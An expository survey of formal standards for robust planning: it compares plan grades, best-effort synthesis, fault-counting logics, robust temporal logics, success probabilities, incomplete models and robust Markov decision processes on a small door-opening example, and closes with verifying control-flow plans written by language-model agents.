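Pistore and Vardi looked for standards between weak and strong. They fix a plan and imagine two players who take turns choosing the outcomes of its actions. Player A tries to make the plan fail, and player E tries to make it succeed. Each turn lasts for any finite number of actions, except the last, which goes on forever. A plan meets the standard AE, for example, if E can still achieve the goal after A takes the first turn.

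The plan has to be strong if only A has a turn, but only weak if only E does. For the goal of reaching p, AE is the same as strong cyclic. When the agent rattles the door, A can keep it shut for a million attempts but must eventually give the turn to E, who opens it. When the agent kicks the door, A can send the agent to s5 at once.

Pistore and Vardi proved that only eight of the infinitely many possible orders of play differ in strength: A, E, AE, EA, AEA, EAE, and two in which the players alternate forever. If the goal is just to reach a state, only three remain (weak, strong cyclic and strong). Once E has brought about p, "p holds eventually" is true whatever A does next, so extra turns for A make no difference.

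The additional grades are useful for other goals. In one of Pistore and Vardi's examples, an agent builds a tower of three blocks. The tower may collapse when the agent adds a block, and also while it waits, because somebody may bump the table. If the goal is to build the tower and keep it standing forever, there is a plan that meets AE but none that meets AEA, since A could use the last turn to knock the tower down. If the tower only has to stand again and again, a plan of rebuilding it works even when the players alternate forever. AE adds nothing for the goal of keeping p true throughout. If every partial execution has a continuation on which p never fails, then p never fails on any execution, and the plan is already strong. (A remark in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round. It treats A and AE as equivalent for reaching p and different for maintaining it.)

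From s1, the eight grades do not distinguish π1 from π5, because both are only weak. But π5 kicks the door when the agent has the key, and from s3 it leads straight to the dead end.

### Strategies that no other strategy beats

To see what is wrong with π5, we can compare it with the alternatives. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, use a comparison that game theorists call weak dominance. An environment strategy specifies how the environment would respond to every possible sequence of the agent's actions. An agent's strategy σ and an environment strategy γ together produce exactly one course of events, Play(σ, γ). Strategy σ₁ dominates σ₂ for a goal φ if,

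for every environment strategy γ, whenever Play(σ₂, γ) satisfies φ, so does Play(σ₁, γ).

It strictly dominates σ₂ if, in addition, σ₂ does not dominate σ₁. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

For example, π1 strictly dominates π2. If the environment responds to a1 with s3, both policies continue with a3 and get the same result. If it responds with s2, π1 always succeeds because it uses the key, but π2 succeeds only if the kick works.

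The philosopher John Horty had ordered single choices in a similar way in stit logic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* states his definition for histories with numerical values. Choice cell K′ is at least as good as K if, for every combination of choices by the other agents, every history left open by K′ is at least as valuable as every history left open by K. An action is optimal if no other action is strictly better. If we give value 1 to histories that reach p and 0 to the rest, the key is strictly better than every other option in s2. In s1, a1 is strictly better than a6, but waiting is also optimal, because some histories on which the agent waits now still reach p later. Comparing whole strategies solves this problem, since π1 strictly dominates waiting forever.

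When nature is not an agent, Horty's ordering also has no cases in which to compare two actions, so it has to compare every outcome of one with every outcome of the other. Environment strategies provide these cases and avoid the earlier difficulty with treating nature as an agent. An environment strategy includes a response to a1 and a response to a6, so it is compatible with whatever the agent does.

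Checking a strategy against all possible rivals would be hopeless, but there is a simpler test. The value of a situation for the agent is

- winning, if some strategy guarantees the goal from there,
- losing, if the goal is out of reach whatever happens, and
- pending otherwise.

A strategy's value in each situation depends on whether it is certain to succeed from there, certain to fail, or neither. A strategy is best-effort if and only if it achieves the highest available value in every situation it can lead to.

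| State | Highest available value | Actions in the seven policies that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | pending | a1 |
| s2 | winning | a2 (key), and also a7 (rattling) if retries are fair |
| s3 | pending | a3 |
| s4 | winning | waiting |
| s5 | losing | waiting |

π1 passes in every row, so it is best-effort. π6 differs from it only in rattling the door in s2. If the environment may keep the door shut forever, rattling is merely pending where the key would be winning, and π6 fails the test. If we assume that retries are fair, rattling is winning as well and π6 is also best-effort. The other five policies fail under both assumptions.

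A best-effort strategy always exists, and if the agent has a strategy that guarantees the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin find a best-effort strategy by combining the solutions of several games. Without special assumptions about the environment, two games are enough. In the first, the environment is hostile, and the solution gives the states from which the agent can force a win, here s2 and s4, with a2 as the winning move in s2. In the second, the environment cooperates, and the solution gives a route to p from every state where one exists, using a1 in s1 and a3 in s3. The agent follows the first solution where it can force a win and the second everywhere else, which gives π1.

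Finding a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as looking for a guaranteed one, hence the paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". For goals in temporal logic, both problems can take doubly exponential time in the length of the goal. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) adapted the method to planning, where the goal is usually short and the description of the world is long. Their planner took only slightly longer than one that looks for strong plans. In their example, a robot builds an arch from blocks, and a person can move the blocks after each of the robot's actions. No strong plan exists because the person can always take the arch apart, but a best-effort robot keeps building in case the person helps or makes a mistake.

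*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends the same approach to goals in several tiers, so the agent can have fallback goals. If the environment happens to respond in a way that lets the agent guarantee a goal, the agent switches to guaranteeing it.

### What best effort leaves open

Best effort is close to the definition of "try your best" in P-CTL*, but it doesn't require the agent to prefer a lasting chance to a gamble. Suppose the agent is in s2 without the key. If retries may fail forever, rattling and kicking are both best-effort, since rattling is no better than kicking in an environment where a kick would open the door and rattling never would. We have to assume fairness to conclude that the agent should rattle.

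Best effort also permits delay. An agent that waits for a million steps in s2 and then uses the key is certain to succeed, so its strategy is as good as π1 by this standard. If time matters, the goal has to include a deadline. The fairness assumption then no longer guarantees that π6 succeeds, because fairness doesn't limit how many times the door can stay shut before it opens.

Writing an assumption about the environment into the goal, so that "achieve φ, assuming E" becomes "achieve φ or make E false", can make a bad strategy count as best-effort. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin show this with an example from *Star Wars*. The droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship. He knows that he will be dismantled if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if the ship has to leave before he finishes. His only hope is that Luke Skywalker turns up, in which case he will be rescued two steps later. The sensible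 strategy is to keep loading. But if these rules are written into the goal as a condition, we also have to consider an environment that breaks them by sparing C-3PO if he does nothing and dismantling him if he works. Doing nothing is the best response to that environment, so it becomes a best-effort strategy for the new goal, even though it is fatal under the actual rules. They avoid this by excluding environment strategies that break the rules before comparing the agent's options.

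*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) studies a stricter standard. A good-enough strategy must succeed whenever some sequence of actions would have succeeded, given what the environment did. The agent therefore has to do as well as somebody who knew the environment's behaviour in advance. For the safe whose code is 17 or 42, no strategy is good enough, because the code the agent didn't enter would sometimes have worked. Entering either code is still best-effort. The stricter standard suits tasks where hindsight wouldn't help the agent, but many other tasks have no good-enough strategy.

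### Surviving a given number of faults

Engineers often want to know how many things can go wrong before a system fails. McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, designed the logic RoCTL* for such questions. It extends CTL* with two operators and a label for states that count as failures when the system enters them. A path is failure-free if no state after its first has this label. The two operators have these truth conditions:

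- O φ ("obligatory") is true on a path if φ is true on every failure-free path from the same starting state.
- ▲φ ("robustly") is true on a path if φ is true on that path and on every deviation from it.

A deviation follows the original path up to some point, then takes any possible step, and has no failures after that step. It therefore has at most one more failure than the original path. O F p means that the system reaches p if there are no failures, O▲F p means that it also reaches p if there is one failure, and O▲▲F p means that it reaches p even if there are two.

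RoCTL* has no actions or policies, so we assess a policy by applying RoCTL* to the tree of courses of events that the policy leaves open. We also have to choose what counts as a failure, and here we count a1 leading to s3, a3 or a5 leading to s5, and a7 leaving the door shut. We can't simply label s5 a failure state, because an agent waiting there would enter a failure state again at every step, and RoCTL* requires every state to have at least one failure-free continuation. So we split s5 into a labelled state for arriving and an unlabelled one for being stuck there. We have to separate "in s2 after a failed attempt" from "in s2" in the same way.

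With these labels, O F p is true of every policy except π3, which leads to the dead end even when nothing fails. O▲F p is true only of π1 and π6. If a1 leads to s3, both can still succeed with a3, and if one rattle fails, π6 can rattle again. O▲▲F p is false of every policy, since a1 and a3 may both fail.

The results change if we treat s3 as an ordinary outcome of a1 and not as a failure. π1, π2 and π6 then succeed if nothing goes wrong, but not if a3 fails even once. The other four policies can now miss p without any failure, because π4, π5 and π7 go from s3 to s5 by design. So whether π1 tolerates one fault or none depends on which outcomes we label as faults. An engineered system may have a specification that defines what counts as a fault, but for a robot trying a door the choice is fairly arbitrary.

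An agent that starts in s2 and rattles the door survives any finite number of failures, so the formula stays true however many ▲ operators we add. But "p holds eventually on all paths" is still false, because on one path the failures never end. Counting faults is another way to justify strong cyclic plans, and it requires no assumptions about probabilities.

The order of operators matters in RoCTL*. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues describe a system with a fuse and a battery that can supply power for one step after the fuse blows. Let φ mean that the system has power now and at the next step. The formula O G▲φ is true because whenever the fuse blows, the battery supplies power for one more step. The formula O▲G φ is false because one blown fuse eventually leaves the system without power. The second formula would be true if the fuse reset itself.

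McCabe-Dansted and colleagues show that every RoCTL* formula can be translated into CTL*, so the new operators add no expressive power. But each nested ▲ can make the translation exponentially longer, and they prove that no translation avoids this. RoCTL* is therefore mainly useful for writing robustness requirements briefly.

### Small violations for small violations

The logics described so far do not limit the damage when an assumption fails. Suppose we require that if the network always works, a robot always reports its position. In ordinary logic, this conditional is true as soon as the network fails once, even if the robot then never reports again. In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) wanted small violations of an assumption to lead only to small violations of the system's guarantees. They replaced true and false with five values, which correspond to five ways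 "always p" can turn out.

| Value | What happens to "always p" |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p is true at every moment |
| 0111 | p is false at some moments, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p is true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | p is true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p is never true |

A conditional has the value 1111 if its consequent's value is at least as high as its antecedent's. Otherwise it has the value of its consequent. If the network fails a few times (0111) and the robot misses a few reports (0111), the requirement is fully met (1111). If the network still fails only a few times but the robot keeps missing some reports and sending others forever, the requirement has the value 0011.

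Only 1111 counts as true, and the other four values are degrees of falsehood. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) uses the same values for branching time, and *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) uses them for ATL. In the ATL version, the value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is the highest value of φ that group A can guarantee by its choice of strategies, whatever the other agents do.

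To apply robust ATL to the five-state domain, we must include nature as a player that determines the outcomes of actions. ⟨⟨α⟩⟩G p then has the value 1111 in s4, where p is already true and stays true. In s2 it has the value 0111, because the agent can use the key and p will be false only until the door opens. In the other three states it has the value 0000, because the agent cannot guarantee that p will ever be true. The goal of reaching p, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F p, has no intermediate values. It is 1111 in s2 and s4 and 0000 elsewhere, just as in ordinary ATL, so robust ATL cannot distinguish between the seven policies when the agent starts in s1.

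The grammar of robust ATL also limits what we can require, because conditionals can connect only statements about states, such as what one group can guarantee and what another can. The requirement about the network, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(G network → G report), concerns a single course of events and a single strategy, so it can be expressed only in the larger logic, robust ATL\*. Murano and colleagues prove that the five values do not raise the worst-case complexity of checking a formula against a model in either logic. But checking takes only polynomial time for robust ATL, while it can take doubly exponential time for robust ATL\*.

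"Small" has an unusual meaning here. A robot that misses a billion reports and then recovers gets 0111, while one that misses a single report every century, forever, gets 0011. This ranking may be reasonable for a system meant to settle down after a disturbance, but it would be a poor one for a pacemaker, for which RoCTL*'s count of faults is more informative.

### Success probabilities

If we know how likely the outcomes are, we can rank policies by their probability of success. Let q be the probability that a1 leads to s2, r the probability that a3 leads to s4, and k the probability that a kick opens the door. Suppose each rattle has the same positive chance of working. The probabilities of ever reaching p from s1 are as follows.

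| Policy | Probability of reaching p | With even odds |
|---|---|---|
| π1 (key, a3) | q + (1 − q)r | 0.75 |
| π2 (kick, a3) | qk + (1 − q)r | 0.5 |
| π3 (a6) | 0 | 0 |
| π4 (key, a4) | q | 0.5 |
| π5 (kick, a4) | qk | 0.25 |
| π6 (rattle, a3) | q + (1 − q)r | 0.75 |
| π7 (rattle, a4) | q | 0.5 |

π1 and π6 come out on top whatever the probabilities are. The order of the others can change. If kicks and a3 both work half the time, π2 succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever q is, while π4 succeeds with probability q. π4 is therefore better if a1 usually leads to s2, and π2 is better if it usually leads to s3.

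The two best policies, π1 and π6, differ when there is a deadline. With even odds, π1 reaches p within two steps with probability 0.75, and more steps don't raise that. π6 reaches p within n steps with probability 0.75 − 0.5ⁿ, for n of at least 2, which is 0.5 for two steps, 0.625 for three and about 0.749 for ten.

Probabilities also settle the case that the formula for "try your best" could not. Suppose again that s1 has an extra action that always leads to s3. A policy that takes this action and then a3 succeeds with probability r, which is less than π1's q + (1 − q)r unless q is 0 or r is 1. Like the formula, best effort doesn't rank π1 above this policy. An environment strategy's response to a3 may depend on how the agent got to s3, so a3 could succeed after the extra action and fail after a1. The probability calculation assumes that a3 has the same chance of success in both cases. That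 assumption is often reasonable, and without it we have no basis for preferring π1.

Aminof and colleagues connect this standard with best effort. They call a situation winning for a policy if the policy succeeds from there with probability 1, losing if the probability is 0, and pending otherwise. A policy is stochastic best-effort if it achieves the best available of these three values in every situation it can reach. In the five-state domain, π1 and π6 are stochastic best-effort, and the other five policies are not.

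Every policy that maximises the probability of success is best-effort in this sense. If such a policy had no chance of success in some situation where another policy had one, switching to the other policy there would raise its overall probability of success. But a best-effort policy need not maximise that probability. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between a bet with a 0.7 probability of winning and one with a 0.1 probability. Both are pending, so both are best-effort. This is a serious limitation if the agent knows the odds. If it doesn't, the standard still requires it to place one of the bets rather than walk away.

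Best effort is also less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Aminof and colleagues prove that if a finite-memory policy is best-effort under one set of probabilities, it is best-effort under every other set with the same possible outcomes. They assume that the possible outcomes depend only on the current state and action, and that their probabilities never fall below some positive minimum. A planner can therefore assign even odds to all possible outcomes, find an optimal policy, and rely on it being best-effort under the true probabilities. The policy may not be optimal under the true probabilities, as swapping the odds of the two bets shows. The result does not cover mistakes about which outcomes are possible.

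An optimal policy may not exist. Aminof and colleagues describe a domain in which an agent can try once for its goal, with a chance of success of 1/3 if it acts immediately, 2/5 if it waits one step, 3/7 if it waits two, and so on. The chance keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so waiting one more step before trying is always better, yet an agent that waits forever never succeeds.

### Where the standards disagree

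The following table applies the standards to the seven policies from s1. a1 leading to s3 is a fault in the first fault count but not in the second. A dash means the policy can miss p even without faults. The probabilities are based on even odds.

| Policy | Grade | Best effort | Best effort, fair retries | Faults survived (s3 a fault) | Faults survived (s3 not a fault) | Probability of p | Probability of p in two steps |
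|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | weak | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| π2 | weak | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π3 | none | no | no | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| π4 | weak | no | no | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π5 | weak | no | no | 0 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| π6 | weak | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| π7 | weak | no | no | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No standard ranks another policy above π1, so an agent in this domain can follow π1 without choosing between the standards. The standards differ mainly in how they rank π6. It ties with π1 if the agent has unlimited time and a persistent agent will eventually open the door. It is worse than π1 if somebody may have bolted the door or if the agent is in a hurry.

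A strong plan is worth insisting on when one exists, because its guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities or fairness. When none exists, as in s1, requiring one gives the agent no guidance. A strong cyclic plan is a good substitute when retries take little time or effort and one failure doesn't make the next more likely, as with a gripper that sometimes drops a block, but a bad one when repeated failure is a sign that the action will never work.

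Best effort is the most useful of these standards for an agent that knows what can happen but not how likely it is. It always gives an answer and, unlike the grades, rules out π2, π4 and π5. But it often allows many strategies, including some that are very unlikely to succeed.

Counting faults makes sense when faults are rare, independent and about equally likely. Otherwise, a plan that survives more faults can be less likely to succeed. Suppose the agent has two steps, each rattle opens the door with probability 0.1, and everything else has even odds. π6 then succeeds with probability 0.3 and π4 with probability 0.5, although on the first count π6 survives a fault and π4 survives none.

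Success probabilities are the best guide when good data support them, since only they let a planner weigh a likely mishap against an unlikely one. But if the probabilities are invented, the planner should not rely on small differences in them between policies. It would do better to use them only to find best-effort policies, and to choose among those on other grounds, such as speed.

Under all of these standards, as applied here, being stuck in s5 is no worse than waiting in s1 forever, because neither reaches p. An owner who would rather have an idle robot than a stranded one has to make avoiding s5 part of the goal. If avoiding s5 matters more than reaching p, staying in s1 is a strong plan.

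## Which possible failures a plan should have to survive

Every standard for robustness takes the set of possible futures as given. Using the key (a2) in s2 is a strong plan because the table of actions lists only one result for it, but real keys sometimes snap. In a footnote, Müller concedes that if a model includes every real possibility, perhaps nobody ever has a strategy that guarantees anything non-trivial. Someone peeling an apple normally ignores the chance that the knife will break or an earthquake will strike. If the model includes these events, her strategy admits some histories in which the apple never gets peeled, so she does not count as seeing to it that the apple will be peeled.

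The philosopher John Pollock makes a similar point in *Planning Agents*. Plans sometimes fail because the planner believes something false, but more often because it doesn't know something relevant. No planner in the real world knows everything relevant, so none can construct a plan guaranteed to work.

Before calling a plan robust, someone has to decide which possible futures it must survive. Müller suggests using minimal models, which depend on a description of the situation rather than mirroring the whole world. He leaves the details to another paper, so his account, like Dowty's inertia futures, still needs a rule for excluding events such as earthquakes.

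He says that which possibilities matter often depends on context. By lax standards, a person hit by a bus may have been crossing the street, while by stricter ones he was only running into it. This may be right about the meaning of "crossing", but the owner of a delivery robot needs a rule that doesn't vary with context, because the bus is equally dangerous under both standards.

### Planning for the most plausible outcomes

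In *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*, Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013) rank by plausibility both the worlds an agent considers possible and the possible events for each action. Each event has preconditions and effects. To predict an action's results, the planner pairs each world with every event that can occur in it. It ranks the pairs by the plausibility of the event, then breaks ties by the plausibility of the world. Finally, it groups the results that the agent will be unable to tell apart.

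A strong plan has to reach the goal whichever group the agent ends up in, while a "strong plausibility" plan only has to reach it in the most plausible groups at each step.

In their example, a woman wants to get down to her basement unharmed. She will probably trip if she goes down in the dark. She is next to a light switch and believes, but doesn't know, that the bulb works. Going down in the dark is a weak plan, since she might not trip. She has no strong plan without a spare bulb. Flicking the switch and then going down is a strong plausibility plan, and is what most people would do.

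If the bulb turns out to be broken, she still goes down the stairs under this plan, because it consists of two actions and no condition. Andersen and colleagues therefore envisage an agent that monitors the results of its actions and plans again after a surprise. The planner already generated the broken-bulb situation during its search, so it can start from there. If she has a spare bulb, her new plan is to turn the switch off, replace the bulb, turn the switch on and go down. If the spare is faulty too, she can plan again. Replanning can produce the repeated attempts of a strong cyclic plan, although each plan she makes is short.

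Replanning after a surprise helps only if the agent can still reach the goal. Suppose an agent in s2 has lost its key. It thinks that a kick will probably open the door, and that any single rattle will probably leave it shut. Kicking the door is then a strong plausibility plan, but rattling it any fixed number of times is not. If the kick goes wrong, the agent ends up in s5, where no new plan can reach the goal. The plausibility ordering doesn't represent how unlikely or how bad this outcome is.

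Small risks also add up. If each of 20 steps independently has its most plausible outcome nine times out of ten, the whole plan goes as expected only about 12% of the time.

Andersen and colleagues assume that the description of the domain is given, and leave learning from surprises to future work. If the basement wiring is dead but the woman's model allows only for broken bulbs, she will conclude after each replacement that the new bulb is broken too. She needs a way to allow for errors in the model.

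### Planning with a model that may be wrong

People who write models for planners often know which parts are doubtful. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, describes a way to mark these parts. In one example, a robot moves balls between rooms, and the modeller suspects that its gripper has a fault that would let it lift only light balls. The gripper may also be dirty, which would make the balls dirty. The modeller therefore lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball, and "the ball is dirty" as a possible effect. Each can be real or not, so there are four candidate models.

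The modeller can give each doubtful item a probability, with 1/2 as the default. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the candidate models in which it works:

R(π) = the sum of Pr(D) over all candidate models D in which π reaches the goal.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a plan of two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it has a suspected precondition, which is not met. The second achieves the goal if it has a possible effect. The plan therefore fails only if the precondition is real and the effect is not. If each has a probability of 0.5 of being real, the plan's robustness is 3/4. If the precondition's probability is instead 0.9, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

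In this calculation, an action whose precondition isn't met has no effect, and the agent carries on. If one failed action ended the whole plan, adding a second way to reach the goal would be useless.

The approach assumes that the real world matches one of the candidates. A plan to replace the bulb can have a robustness of 1 and still fail if the basement wiring is faulty and no candidate includes that fault.

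The number of candidate models doubles with every doubtful item. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, show that calculating robustness is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their first method translated the task into a standard planning problem with hidden facts, but could handle only small problems. Their planner PISA searches for robust plans directly, and in most of the tested domains it was faster than a leading rival and found better plans. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) extends this work by also learning from records of plans that worked. Its method generates a weighted set of candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. Such methods save the modeller work, but records of successful plans may not include the rare failures that matter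 most for robustness.

### A key that might snap

Allowing for errors in the model can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose an agent in s2 has four equally likely candidate models. In three of them, the key opens the door. In the fourth, the key snaps and permanently jams the lock, so a2 leads to s5. Rattling (a7) works the same way in all four, and we assume that retries are fair.

| Candidate model | Use the key (a2) | Rattle until the door opens (a7) |
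|---|---|---|
| D1 | reaches s4 | reaches s4 |
| D2 | reaches s4 | reaches s4 |
| D3 | reaches s4 | reaches s4 |
| D4 | ends in s5 | reaches s4 |
| Robustness | 3/4 | 1 |

In the original model, a2 was strong and a7 only strong cyclic. Now a7 is the more robust action for any nonzero probability of D4. The change also affects policies that start in s1. In the original model, no standard ranked any policy above π1, which uses the key. With even odds for everything else, π1's probability of success now drops from 0.75 to 0.625, while that of π6, which rattles the door, stays at 0.75.

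With a deadline, it can be best to combine the two actions. Suppose the agent has time for two steps, and each rattle opens the door with probability 1/2. Using the key succeeds with probability 0.75, and so does rattling twice. Rattling once and then using the key if necessary fails only if the rattle fails and D4 is true, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. The agent has to rattle first because a snapped key rules out further attempts.

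Failed attempts can also indicate which candidate model is right. If the door may be bolted, rattling it ten times without opening it is evidence that it is. The plans of Nguyen and colleagues are fixed sequences of actions, so they cannot change in response to such evidence.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A modeller may know what can happen but have only rough estimates of how likely it is. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of their outcomes, and rewards. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with an "uncertainty set" U of alternatives. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits this idea to papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward in the worst case:

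V(π) = the lowest value, over all P in U, of the expected total reward of π under P.

Later rewards usually count for less. The planner looks for the policy with the highest V(π).

This standard does not require the modeller to say how likely each alternative is, but it makes the choice of U even more important. If D4 is in the set, the worst case for using the key is failure, even if the chance of its snapping is one in a billion. If the set also includes a model in which the door is welded shut, every policy has the same worst case, and the standard cannot help choose between them. Müller's problem therefore also arises in worst-case planning, because no plan looks good if the set contains too many possibilities.

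How the uncertain probabilities are related also matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, left and right. Left leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state. Right leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise to the bad state. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, then returns to the start.

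If the agent knows p, it should go left when p is above 1/2 and right when it is below. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always goes the same way might always end up in the bad state. But if it chooses by tossing a fair coin each time, it reaches the good state half the time whatever p is.

Tossing a coin works only because the same p governs both actions. Many algorithms instead assume that the probabilities for each state and action can vary separately, an assumption called (s,a)-rectangularity. Left and right could then both lead to the bad state, and tossing a coin would guarantee nothing. Pérez (2026) explains in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that this assumption gives more conservative results but makes the problem easier. The planner then needs to consider only policies that assign one fixed action to each state. If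 the probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the example.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for unrestricted sets, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may depend on the agent's past. Memory can help, for instance, if we change Grand-Clément's example so that p is either 0 or 1. A single attempt then reveals the value of p, and an agent that remembers the result can reach the good state every time afterward.

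Assuming (s,a)-rectangularity is a poor choice when one hidden fault affects many actions. A gripper that is too weak for heavy balls in one room will also be too weak in the next, but a rectangular model treats its failures in the two rooms as unrelated.

### Improving plans without looking for the best one

A planner can also choose not to list all the relevant futures in advance. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) argues for this, starting from the claim that agents must choose whole plans, not single actions. Suppose an agent has to transport a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Taking both at once may be better than any other single trip, even though it could damage the springs. But if there is time, two separate trips are better still, and an agent that compares only single trips will miss this.

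Pollock objects to the seemingly natural rule that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value, because almost every plan has such a competitor. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 10, delivery to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery afterwards is worth 5. "Office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, which is more than "office 1" alone. "Office 1, then recharge" is worth 15, which is more than either, and adding another useful task to a competing plan can produce a plan worth even more. Outside toy problems there is usually no best plan, so the robot could not adopt any plan under this rule.

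A "universal plan", which covers everything the agent will ever do, could not be extended in this way, but an agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

He proposes that agents make small plans and merge those they have adopted into a "master plan". An agent should make a change C to its master plan M if and only if the change raises the plan's expected value:

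expected value of M after C − expected value of M > 0.

A change can remove some plans and add others. For example, an agent can make two separate trips instead of the single trip with the gold and silver. Pollock calls this "locally global planning". Unlike a satisficing agent, which keeps a plan once it is good enough, Pollock's agent replaces its plan whenever it finds a better one.

Pollock's main example in *Against Optimality* is a rover on an unfamiliar planet. The rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is loose enough to trap it, and then has to plan detours. If it sees a sandstorm coming, it needs a new goal of finding shelter. Nobody could have listed all such discoveries before the rover set off. Pollock accepts that optimisation can work for a machine with a narrow task, such as a robot that delivers mail.

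Defenders of standard decision theory can reply that an agent should choose the best of the options it has thought of, even if somebody could invent a better one. This set is finite, so there is always a best option or a tie. The office robot compares four plans (office 1 or office 2, with or without recharging) and picks "office 1, then recharge". This rule also avoids a weakness in Pollock's. If the robot has no plans yet, adding "office 2" raises the value of its master plan, so Pollock's rule allows the change even if the robot has also thought of "office 1". The robot can correct this later only if it doesn't have to act first.

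The reply is convincing about choosing between known options. But it doesn't include a rule for when to stop looking for more options, and an agent could satisfy it by thinking of very few. Expected values are also hard to calculate in Pollock's theory, as he acknowledges, because there are so many possible courses of events.

Comparing options also suggests that a planner can safely ignore a possible failure when including it would not change the choice. An earthquake would interrupt every way of peeling an apple, so the cook can leave it out when she decides how to peel. The agent in s2 can't ignore the chance that its key will snap, because that chance makes rattling the better option. This test cannot help with failures that nobody has thought of, so the agent has to rely on replanning for those.

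### Preparing for failure

An agent that relies on replanning may have to prepare a backup while its main plan is still going well. Suppose the main plan fails with probability f, preparing a backup costs c, and the backup would recover value v after a failure. Preparing the backup is worthwhile if f × v is greater than c. If the agent is certain that its main plan will succeed, it sets f to 0 and calculates that any money spent on a backup is wasted. For example, a cook who plans on the assumption that knives can't break has no reason to bring a spare in case one does.

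The same problem arises for people with ambitious goals. Suppose a violinist is preparing for an orchestra audition. Believing that she will get the job might help her keep practising after a bad week. But if she really believes it, she has no good reason to spend two years of evenings training as a teacher in case she fails. Admitting that she could be wrong might justify a small precaution, but not one that takes this much time. If she has no savings, going without a backup could be disastrous.

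She can avoid this by committing to the job without believing either that she will get it or that she won't. Some philosophers would say that she then intends only to try. But her commitment demands more of her than hoping to win the lottery demands of a ticket holder. She has to turn down work that would prevent her from taking the job, while the ticket holder doesn't have to rearrange anything.

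Her backup plan is a conditional intention to teach if she doesn't get the job. Unlike Anna, who may not care whether Ben comes to the party, the violinist is trying to make the condition false. So she has to practise for the audition, but for the backup she only has to keep teaching available, for example by enrolling on the course in time.

If she combined the plans into one goal, "get the job, and teach if I don't", she could fully achieve it only by getting the job. That goal alone would give her no reason to spend evenings on the course. She has to weigh the value of the course separately against the time it takes away from practice. A master plan in Pollock's sense can include both plans without this problem, because its expected value includes what happens if the audition goes badly.

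## Plans that language-model agents write down

An agent built on a large language model often writes down its plan before it acts, either in prose or as a short program. It then acts by calling software tools, for example to search files or send messages. People can read the plan, so they can try to check it in advance and compare it with what the agent does.

Researchers often treat the plans that language-model agents write down as lists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and checking such plans, and defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions. A plan of this kind was no use to the harbour robot, which had to deliver a container in one case and move it in another.

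### Turning a program into a tree

A program can contain branches and loops. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a system that checks plans in a restricted form of Python before the agent carries them out. Their main example is an agent that handles alerts about a company's computers. A simplified plan for such an agent could look like this:

```
alert = get_last_alert()
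if alert.important:
    request_approval(alert)
for file in alert.attachments:
    scan(file)
if alert.important:
    isolate(alert.computer)
```

CaMeLoT parses the program and builds a finite graph whose states are points in the program. A tool call becomes one state. An "if" becomes a state with two branches that later merge. A loop becomes a state from which the program can repeat the loop or leave it. The graph also records which tools the plan has already called, so isolating a computer with approval and isolating it without approval are different states.

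Unrolling this graph gives a tree in which the agent has only one option at each moment, and the branches represent what it may find out. Nikolaou and colleagues state requirements for the tree in CTL. The first of these two formulas is a safety requirement, and the second requires the plan to terminate:

A G (the plan isolates a computer → it has requested approval)

A F done

Since the tree contains only what the plan allows, A means "on all paths that the plan allows". Baral and Zhao needed a separate quantifier, Aπ, to express this.

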